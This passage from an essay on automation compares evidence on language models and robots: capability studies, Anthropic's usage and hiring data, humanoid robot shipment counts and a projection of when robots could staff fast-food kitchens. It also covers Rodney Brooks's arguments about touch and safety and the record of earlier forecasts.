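Mertens and colleagues estimated β at −0.31. For a task with a 60 percent chance of success, making it ten times longer reduces the chance to about 52 percent. A steeper curve would mean that models do almost all short tasks and almost no long ones. The boundary between the two would move as models improve, and workers would get little warning before models could do their tasks. The evaluation group METR had found a pattern closer to this in 170 research and software-engineering tasks. In their broader sample, Mertens and colleagues found models improving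 at short and long tasks together, which they compare to a rising tide.

The best models' success rate on tasks that take a person three to four hours rose from about 50 percent in the second quarter of 2024 to about 65 percent in the third quarter of 2025. The newest models in the sample, such as GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4.1, had several successors by December 2026, so these results understate what models could do by then.

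Success rates also differed between kinds of work, and ranged from 47 percent for legal tasks to 73 percent for installation, maintenance and repair. The models were better at a mechanic's written work than at a lawyer's, but most of what a mechanic does wasn't in the sample, so the results don't show that the models could replace more mechanics than lawyers.

Sartor and colleagues corrected for this by multiplying two figures from the same project, the share of a job family's tasks that passed the first screen and the share of answers that evaluators accepted. Language models acceptably completed 12 percent of all tasks in construction and extraction and 52 percent in computing and mathematics. Nearly all of the difference came from the screen, because the share of tasks with something for a language model to do varied by a factor of five between job families, while acceptance rates ranged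 only from about 50 to 69 percent.

The corrected figures rank job families in much the same order as the language-model exposure index, with a rank correlation of 0.91. This lends some support to the index, but the robot index has not been checked in this way. The main exception was law, which ranked second of the 22 families in the index but tenth in the evaluations, because 85 percent of legal tasks passed the screen but only half of the answers were acceptable.

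Robots can do three-quarters of physical tasks and language models only about half of computing tasks, which doesn't show that machines learned physical work first, because the two figures use very different standards. Robots get credit for a task they may be able to do only on a purpose-built site, while a language model gets credit only if somebody who knows the job would use its answer unedited.

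The rates of progress are easier to compare, but only roughly. Legate-Yang and Massenkoff estimate that each year over the past 50 years, robots have become able to do about 2 percent of the physical work they previously could not do. At that pace, the amount of physical work robots can't do halves about every 34 years. Mertens and colleagues found that the failure rate of language models halves every 2.4 to 3.2 years. The robot figure is an average over half a century, while the language model figure covers about 18 months, and robots have lately been improving much faster than their historical average. Still, the different periods probably don't fully explain a more than tenfold difference.

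The evidence on capability suggests that programmers would be automated before sewer repairers, whose physical tasks robots mostly cannot do in any setting. The evidence is less conclusive for cooks, because food preparation is close to average for robot exposure and neither robot study separates kitchens that make the same four burgers all day from those that change their menu every week.

### What people use language models for

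In March 2026 Anthropic published a measure called observed exposure, the closest thing to a record of how language models are deployed. It starts from 2023 ratings by Tyna Eloundou and colleagues, who gave a task 1 if a language model alone could make it at least twice as fast, 0.5 if the model would need extra software, and 0 otherwise. Anthropic then looked for the same tasks in records of how people used its Claude models at work. A task counts in full if people hand all of it to the model, and half if they work on it with the model. Anthropic weights the tasks by the time they take. If a job consisted of three equally long tasks, one automated, one shared with the model and one done without it, its observed exposure would be 50 percent.

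In computing and mathematics, language models could in theory speed up 94 percent of tasks, but Claude covered only 33 percent. In office and administrative work, the theoretical share was 90 percent. Part of the gap comes from the limits of the models, and part from legal restrictions, missing software or the need for a person to check the result. For example, Eloundou and colleagues rated authorising drug refills as fully feasible, and Anthropic agreed but had not seen Claude do it.

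Differences between single occupations are even larger. Computer programmers had the highest coverage, at 75 percent, and data entry keyers had 67 percent. Thirty percent of workers, including cooks, dishwashers and bartenders, had no coverage because their tasks hardly ever appeared in the records. The quarter of workers with the most coverage earned 47 percent more on average than those with none, and were almost four times as likely to have a graduate degree. The old expectation that low-paid workers would come first was wrong for the use of language models.

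Programmers still choose what to ask for and read the answers, so coverage of 75 percent does not mean that three-quarters of their work has gone. In a report from January, Anthropic found that just over half of conversations on its website involved people learning, revising or getting feedback. Companies that connected Claude directly to their own software mostly used it to complete tasks automatically.

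People may be shifting towards handing over whole tasks. By June, Anthropic could compare ordinary chat with Claude Code, a tool that lets the model work on its own for long stretches. A typical blog post took 13 exchanges in chat and Anthropic's office assistant, Cowork, but a single instruction in Claude Code. About two-thirds of the difference in independence between the products came from people delegating more of the work on the same kinds of tasks, and the rest came from people using the products for different tasks.

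The June report did not update the 33 percent figure, but it included a survey in which about 9,700 Claude users estimated what share of their own work AI could already do entirely by itself. Their estimates were generally above observed exposure and below the theoretical figures. Over a third expected AI to be able to do most or nearly all of their tasks within a year. People with at least 15 years of experience put the current share about ten percentage points lower than people in their first year did. Asked what AI would never be able to do, respondents usually mentioned judgement and knowing the situation.

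These views come from people who already use Claude often. Computing workers made up about 30 percent of the respondents but only 4 percent of US employment, and few food workers, drivers or builders appeared in either the survey or the usage records. The observed figures, by contrast, undercount AI use because they leave out what people do with other companies' models. For programmers, total AI coverage is probably higher than Anthropic reports.

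Anthropic found that work conversations typical of the best-paid third of occupations used about twice as many tokens (the units of text a model processes) as those typical of the worst-paid third. AI developers charge by the token, so using a model tends to cost more where the wages it might save are higher. This reduces the advantage of automating well-paid work, though the report does not convert tokens into dollars or compare them with the pay saved.

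Since language models arrived, automation has been deployed more widely in knowledge work than in burger flipping, and the evidence for this is about as clear as economic data ever get. Programmers use language models for most kinds of task in their job, while there are at most a few dozen frying robots, too few to make a difference to hundreds of thousands of cooks. The order is less clear over a longer period, because conveyor broilers were cooking burgers long before a program could write code from a plain-English request.

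### Hiring and unemployment in office jobs

If language models were replacing office workers, unemployment should have risen more among people in the occupations that use them most. Anthropic looked for this in the Current Population Survey, the US government's monthly household survey. It compared the quarter of workers with the highest coverage against the 30 percent with none, before and after the release of ChatGPT in late 2022. The gap between the two groups' unemployment rates grew slightly, but the increase was statistically indistinguishable from zero.

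The comparison could have detected a difference of about one percentage point. Unemployment in the exposed group was around 3 percent, so a white-collar recession that doubled it to 6 percent would have been obvious, but a loss of one job in 200 would have been too small to detect. Anthropic also cites Martha Gimbel and colleagues at the Budget Lab at Yale, who reasoned in 2025 that a major disruption would change the mix of occupations people hold. They found no unusual change in that mix.

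Young workers are the exception. According to Anthropic, Erik Brynjolfsson, Bharat Chandar and Ruyu Chen (2025) found in records from the payroll company ADP that employment in occupations exposed to AI had fallen by 6 to 16 percent among workers aged 22 to 25. They attributed this mainly to slower hiring rather than dismissals.

Slower hiring may not show up in unemployment figures. A recent graduate who cannot find a first programming job has no previous occupation, so the survey does not count them as an unemployed programmer. They might also stop looking or return to studying. Anthropic therefore counted how many people aged 22 to 25 started a new job each month. The rate for jobs with no AI coverage stayed at about 2 percent. The rate for the most exposed jobs began to fall behind in 2024 and dropped by about half a percentage point. Averaged over the period since ChatGPT's release,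 hiring of young people into exposed jobs was 14 percent lower than in 2022. There was no such fall among workers over 25.

This result is suggestive and matches the payroll study, but it is only just statistically significant. Some of the young people may have stayed in their jobs or taken different ones, and surveys often record job changes wrongly. The comparison also depends on whether 2022 was a normal year for hiring programmers. I doubt that AI is the only cause of the decline, and neither dataset can show how much of it AI caused.

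The newest evidence comes from a single company. *How employment is changing at Anthropic* (Wilmers, Catipon and colleagues, 2026) reports that junior positions have become a smaller share of the company's technical hiring. Over the same period, the use of AI agents (programs that carry out tasks by themselves) grew rapidly, and by August agents were working six hours for every hour worked by an employee. Staff produced more code per person, and sales representatives closed more deals. Checking the agents' work became the bottleneck, and even outside the technical teams, employees would have needed half the working week to read everything their agents wrote. Hiring managers began to put more emphasis on judgement and autonomy, and less on technical knowledge.

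The smaller share of junior positions is what one would expect if models took over the simpler work that used to go to beginners. But the number of junior employees may still have grown, if senior hiring grew faster. Anthropic also sells the technology and uses it more heavily than almost any other company, so its experience may be an early sign of what other firms will do or a poor guide to them. In the June survey of its customers, over a third of respondents put the chance of a junior colleague losing their job within a year above 60 percent, while only 10 percent thought they were likely to lose their own. These answers are hard to reconcile unless most respondents were senior.

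### Cooks and other physical workers

Robots have been reducing employment for longer than language models have, though mostly in factories. Acemoglu, Koster and Ozgen (2025), in *Robots and Workers*, followed employers and employees in the Netherlands from 2009 to 2020. Workers directly affected by robots, such as those doing routine manual work, earned less and were less likely to be employed, while other workers gained. About half of these effects came from differences between the workers, because firms that adopted robots were already hiring people with higher earning potential.

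Anthropic found that US jobs more exposed to robots had larger declines in pay and employment over the past 50 years. Imports and many other changes also affected those jobs, so robots may not have caused all of the decline. Still, if we count from the 1970s, there are good grounds for saying that automation reduced physical jobs first, mostly factory jobs rather than cooking jobs.

There has been no comparable fall in fast-food employment, which has recovered from the pandemic. Economists found small job losses after California's wage rise, but there is no clear sign that machines caused them. In Anthropic's unemployment comparison, cooks are in the group with no AI coverage. Unemployment rose much more in that group than among office workers during the pandemic, but the two groups' rates have since moved in largely similar ways.

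US government projections show demand for cooks, electricians and home care aides growing through 2035, according to *Why hands-on jobs remain less exposed to AI* (Nordqvist, 2026). Anthropic found that, in the previous set of projections, expected growth was 0.6 percentage points lower for every ten points of AI coverage. These forecasts deserve only modest weight. Anthropic notes that they have usually got the direction right but have predicted little better than extending past trends.

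A fall in the number of cooks could also be harder to see than a fall in the number of programmers. Fast-food workers leave so often that a restaurant can shrink its staff without dismissing anyone, and it can cut everyone's hours without changing the headcount. If the California franchisee that cut its daily staff hours had kept every employee on for a few shifts a week, employment statistics would not have changed.

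## Robot supply and forecasts of when physical work follows

Even robots that matched a good cook at every task would not change employment statistics until manufacturers had built a great many of them. In 2026, manufacturers were on course to ship about three times as many humanoid robots as in 2025. Most went to laboratories, stages and visitor attractions, and few to factories or warehouses.

### How many robots there are

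Factory arms are the robots that already do a lot of paid work. According to the International Federation of Robotics (IFR, 2026), factories had a record 5 million industrial robots in operation in 2025 and installed more than 600,000 that year.

Robots built for professional work outside factories sell in smaller numbers. IFR's *Global Sales of Professional Service Robots Surge 24%* (2026) reports that suppliers sold almost 250,000 of them in 2025, including 117,500 for moving goods. Hospitality robots were the second-largest category. IFR's *Service Robots See Global Growth Boom* put their 2024 sales at over 42,000, down 11 percent, though IFR warns against comparing its yearly reports because the sample of suppliers changes. Most hospitality robots guide visitors, display information or let somebody attend by video, rather than cook.

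Humanoids get most of the attention because, in principle, they could work in a kitchen built for people. IFR counted about 7,000 sold in 2025, while the research firm Omdia, cited in Fortune (2026), puts the figure at more than 13,000. Counterpoint Research's *Global Humanoid Robot Installations Reach 16,000 Units in 2025* gives a still higher count. The counts for early 2026 also disagree. Counterpoint Research's *Global Humanoid Robot Shipments Soar Nearly 300 Percent YoY in H1 2026* (2026) gives one, ChinaTechNews' *Humanoid Robot Shipments Surge in China* (2026) gives two others, and Koetsier's *Humanoid Robot Shipments Jump 432%, China Has 95% Market Share* (2026) reports a fourth from the research firm IDC.

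| Who counted | 2025 | First half of 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| IFR | About 7,000 | |
| Omdia | Over 13,000 | |
| Counterpoint Research | 16,000 | Over 22,000 |
| Smart Analytics Global | | 19,100 |
| IDC | | Nearly 25,000 |
| A Chinese industry alliance, Chinese makers only | | Over 30,000 |

Much of the disagreement comes from counting different robots. IFR counts only robots over 140 centimetres tall that are meant for commercial or professional use. Reuters' *Humanoid robot sales tally hit 7,000 globally last year* (2026) adds that IFR excludes consumer and military models, and that the robots must look humanlike and operate autonomously in places designed for people, but don't need legs. Counterpoint includes robots for entertainment and research, markets where small models sell best. By its count, the Chinese company Unitree shipped more than 7,000 humanoids in the first half of 2026, about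 as many as IFR counted worldwide in all of 2025.

The firms also disagree about what the robots are used for. Counterpoint puts over 60 percent of shipments in entertainment, research and the production of training data, 19 percent in service and guidance, 13 percent in manufacturing and 5 percent in warehouses and logistics. TechNode's *Chinese makers accounted for more than 97% of global humanoid robot shipments* (2026), which uses the total of 19,100, puts over 70 percent in "industrial and commercial applications". Both could be true if "commercial" includes robots rented out for entertainment. Counterpoint's categories are more useful here, and its figures imply that factories and warehouses received about 4,000 humanoids in six months.

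Humanoid robot shipments rose again in the third quarter, to more than 16,000, bringing Counterpoint's nine-month total to over 38,000. According to Infox.ru's *Мировые поставки гуманоидных роботов превысили 38 000 экземпляров* (2026), a Russian news report, the growth came mainly from shops, theme parks and public transport, while industrial and warehouse projects were still mostly pilots. In one shop project, which resembles counter work, Galbot and the delivery company Meituan moved Galbot's pharmacy robots from a pilot to regular operation.

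### Shipped robots and working robots

Some of the humanoid robots that ship may never do paid work. Susanne Bieller, IFR's secretary general, told Reuters that research institutions and companies collecting training data bought many of the humanoids sold in 2025. Carmakers were among the earliest customers, and their pilots used single-digit or sometimes double-digit numbers of robots per company. Alex Zhou, founder of the robotics company LinkerBot, estimated that customers installed about 20,000 humanoids in 2025 but only a few thousand were working.

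Agility Robotics' accounts show that a well-known robot may do little paid work. Agility, which listed on the Nasdaq in November 2026, makes Digit, a humanoid that carries plastic storage boxes. Nexithon Technologies' *The Humanoid Deployment Ledger* (2026) reports from Agility's filing that the company had revenue of $174,362 in the first half of the year and sold no robots. Agility counted nine facilities where customers had committed to using Digit, but each had very few robots. It listed three at its best-known site, a warehouse in Georgia run by the logistics company GXO.

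Digit has moved more than 100,000 totes at that warehouse since 2024, or about 140 a day for the whole site over roughly two years. Neither company has published the hours worked or how often a person had to help, so outsiders can't tell whether the robots are slow or just not used much. Agility reports about 98 percent accuracy while Digit is on task. That still means roughly one error in 50, and a tote is much easier to carry than a burger patty.

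Agility also has an order worth more than $300 million for 1,000 robots on a three-year rental, or about $100,000 per robot per year. The customer is a related party, meaning it has ties to Agility, and the order depends on the robots reaching agreed milestones. To break even at that price, a robot has to replace 5,000 paid hours a year at $20 an hour, or about two and a half full-time workers. Patrick Kelleher, GXO's chief executive, said his company had not yet made a return on its humanoids and expected one in a couple of years.

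GXO has meanwhile made a larger plan with another manufacturer, Apptronik, but has so far promised only to test its robot, Apollo. Robotics & Automation News' *GXO and Apptronik plan rollout of up to 1,000 humanoid robots* (2026) reports that from 2027 the companies will try Apollo on picking, packing, sorting and moving boxes in working warehouses. They intend to work towards as many as 1,000 robots by late 2030, starting in North America in late 2027, but only after each use meets productivity and safety targets that both companies have agreed.

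### When there could be a robot for every fast-food worker

How long would manufacturers need to build as many humanoids as there are fast-food workers in the United States? Suppose they ship S robots in 2026 and shipments grow by a fraction g each year. After n years, counting 2026 as the first, the total they have shipped is:

C = S × ((1 + g)^n − 1) ÷ g

Counterpoint expects robot shipments of just over 50,000 in 2026, so S is 50,000. The two workforce figures are O*NET's count of 669,500 fast-food cooks and a rounded 4 million for everyone in fast food, including counter staff. The table shows the year in which the total passes each figure if shipments grow by 50% a year, and if they double every year.

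| Robots needed | Growth of 50% a year | Growth of 100% a year |
|---|---|---|
| 669,500, one per cook | 2031 | 2029 |
| 4 million, one per worker | 2035 | 2032 |
| 12 million, three per worker | 2037 | 2033 |

Neither growth rate is extreme for the industry. Counterpoint expects growth of 210 percent in 2026. Reuters reports that Bank of America forecasts an increase from 90,000 humanoids in 2026 to 1.2 million in 2030, or about 91 percent a year. TechNode reports a projection that implies about 70 percent a year.

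In the last row of the table, robots work more slowly than people, which adds only a year or two. Counting only the 18 percent of robots that went to factories and warehouses doesn't change much either. There would be 4 million of those by 2034 if shipments doubled each year, and by 2039 if they grew 50 percent a year. When growth is this fast, most of the robots ever built are recent, so the dates depend far more on whether the growth continues than on the starting number. Doubling would require manufacturers to ship 3.2 million humanoids in 2032, about five times the number of industrial robots installed in 2025.

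The calculation also assumes that every humanoid in the world goes to an American restaurant. But almost all of them come from Chinese companies, other industries want them too, and restaurants would have to pay for them. Most importantly, it assumes that the robots can do the work. A robot's ability to dance doesn't show that it can cook, and producing more robots doesn't change that. However, a chain could automate part of its kitchens with fryers and bowl lines, without buying any humanoids.

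So the dates are best read as roughly the earliest that humanoids could replace the whole fast-food workforce. They show that manufacturing alone need not delay this by many decades, though some people assume it will.

### Reasons to expect a short delay

Humanoid robots are already fairly cheap. Global Times' *Humanoid robot firms including AgiBot report rapid revenue growth* (2026) gives AgiBot's revenue for the first half of 2026 as nearly $300 million, and Counterpoint credits it with 9,700 humanoids. Even if all the revenue came from those robots, they sold for an average of only about $31,000 each. With $6,000 a year for upkeep and the same interest rate and five-year life as the hypothetical $50,000 machine, a robot at that price would cost about $14,200 a year. It would break even by saving two hours of work a day at $20 an hour. Many of AgiBot's robots are small models for performances,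 and a robot strong enough for a kitchen may cost more. But if a $31,000 robot could do a cook's job, restaurants would have bought thousands by now, so the robot's price is no longer the main problem.

That leaves the software, the part AI can improve fastest. Language models can already write programs that run a robot arm, and within months the best models went from poor to fairly good at handling objects in simulation. If AI also does more of the research, by designing training methods and testing them in simulation, robotics could advance at the pace of software rather than at its historical pace. Recordings of people doing chores also help, because they let a company improve its robots without building more of them. The company can then send a better program overnight to every robot already in use, whereas a restaurant has to train each new cook separately.

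Some factory results are also close to the reliability a restaurant would need. Nexithon Technologies describes an eight-hour trial in which a robot called G2 completed 2,283 tasks without an error. That gives 95 percent confidence that its failure rate was below about one in 760. For a 20-step burger to come out right 99 times in 100, each step can fail only about once in 2,000 tries. The robot also cut the time for one step in making seat-belt parts from 18 seconds to 12.9. One trial of a repetitive factory job doesn't tell us how the robot would handle grease and thawing meat, but work in a fast-food kitchen is repetitive too.

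### Brooks's argument about touch

The best-known case for a long delay comes from the roboticist Rodney Brooks. In *Why Today's Humanoids Won't Learn Dexterity* (2025), he argued that companies were collecting the wrong data. They hoped a robot could learn to use its hands by watching videos of people, but a video does not record what the hands feel.

A human hand has about 17,000 touch receptors in its hairless skin, with around 1,000 at the tip of each finger. Brooks described a demonstration in which a woman took a match from a box and lit it in a few seconds. After an anaesthetic numbed her fingertips, she took about four times as long, although her sight and muscles were unaffected.

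Brooks also pointed out that where machine learning had beaten hand-made rules, as in speech recognition, image labelling and language models, it relied on earlier engineering that put the right data into a form a network could use. For speech, engineers had spent decades finding out which parts of the sound people need to understand it. Nobody had done the same for touch, or even collected much touch data, so more video would not supply what was missing.

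The best replies to Brooks have come from experiments. Physical Intelligence's robots turned a key and spread peanut butter without force sensors, and Figure's robot improved sharply when the company added the kind of human video that Brooks distrusted. In the RoboDojo tests, human operators completed every real task by remote control, without touching the objects, so those tasks do not require a hand with 17,000 receptors.

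Brooks could answer that the operators interpreted the pictures using a lifetime's experience of how objects feel, which a robot trained only on video lacks. Probably the most interesting disagreement is whether a network can work out forces from their visible effects if it sees enough examples. The 2026 results suggest that it can for many household tasks, but they do not show that it can do so reliably. The match demonstration concerned speed more than possibility, since the woman with numb fingers did light the match.

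Touch also matters more in some jobs than in others. A burger chain can give its robot a spatula and identical patties, so the robot has less need for touch. A sewer repairer often has to reach into dirty water and work without seeing. If Brooks is even partly right, sewer repair will be automated later than kitchen work.

### Safety, factories and slow buyers

Brooks also worried about the safety of robots with legs. A walking robot stays upright by pumping energy into its body, and that energy is released if it falls. A robot twice as tall with the same proportions weighs eight times as much, so a small robot falling harmlessly is little evidence that a full-sized one is safe. He advised people to stay at least three metres away from a full-sized walking humanoid, which restaurants could not do because cooks work shoulder to shoulder. He expected plenty of robots called humanoids within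 15 years, but with wheels instead of legs.

A robot on wheels or a fixed base would avoid most of the danger from falling, but its arms would still have to be certified as safe near people and hot oil. According to IFR, the main obstacles to humanoids include safety standards, the expense of training and maintenance, and a weak business case, especially in factories. It also notes that most current uses are specialised and many require teleoperation.

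Factory capacity looks like a weaker reason for delay, at least for the next few years. Agility's plant in Oregon could build up to 10,000 robots a year, but the company had made only about ten of its newest model. AgiBot had built 20,000 humanoids by September 2026. Finding customers with useful work for the robots is currently a bigger problem for manufacturers than factory capacity. Capacity would start to matter if a robot became good enough for restaurants and every chain ordered it at once.

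Even keen buyers adopt robots slowly. GXO started working with Apptronik in 2024, expects the rollout to begin in late 2027, and would reach 1,000 robots around late 2030 if every trial succeeds. Agility hopes to go from nine customer facilities to 25 by the end of 2027. I expect restaurants to take longer still, because they are smaller and more numerous than warehouses and franchisees have to decide separately. None of this delay comes from what the robots can do, and faster AI research would remove little of it.

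### How earlier forecasts have done

*When Will AI Exceed Human Performance?* (Grace, Salvatier and colleagues, 2017) reports a 2016 survey of 352 machine-learning researchers on when AI would match people at particular tasks. The researchers gave an even chance of machines writing high-school essays by 2026, driving trucks by 2027, working in retail by 2031, writing a bestselling book by 2049 and working as surgeons by 2053. So they thought machines would work in retail well before writing a bestseller, much as people had long expected.

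The researchers also expected a robot to fold laundry as well and as fast as a shop assistant by about 2022, and a program to prove new theorems worth publishing in top mathematics journals by about 2060. In early 2026, about four years after the laundry forecast, robots that folded towels were still about five times slower than a person. AI was proving important theorems that same year, more than 30 years earlier than the researchers had expected.

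Other forecasts about physical work have also tended to be too early. Moravec expected robot cooks by 2010. Frey and Osborne's forecast for fast-food cooks runs to about 2033, but after 13 years, frying robots are in a few dozen kitchens at most. Brooks was more careful, predicting in 2018 that dexterous robot hands would become generally available no earlier than 2030 and, he hoped, by 2040.

The gap remains in current forecasts, though they measure different things. Many of the Claude users in Anthropic's June 2026 survey expected AI to be able to do most of their work within a year, whereas Legate-Yang and Massenkoff's cost projection for physical work ran to 40 years. The survey respondents were enthusiasts, and the cost projection assumes that nothing speeds up. I suspect both forecasts will be wrong and the true gap will be much smaller than they suggest.

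Forecasts about robots can be too low as well as too high. Fortune reported in June 2026 that Morgan Stanley expected China to sell around 28,000 humanoids during the year. By Counterpoint's count, the five largest makers, all Chinese, had shipped over 32,000 by the end of September. Bank of America's forecast of 90,000 for the year looks too high, because manufacturers would have to ship more than 50,000 in the last three months, over three times as many as in the previous quarter. Differences in counting explain some of the gaps between these figures, but probably not all.

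It has been harder to forecast what the robots would do than how many would be installed. Early in 2026 Counterpoint Research predicted that cumulative installations would pass 100,000 by 2027, and that logistics, manufacturing and the car industry would take 72 percent of that year's robots. Installations are well on their way to that total. Factories and warehouses took 18 percent of robots in the first half of 2026, so their share would have to quadruple to match the forecast.
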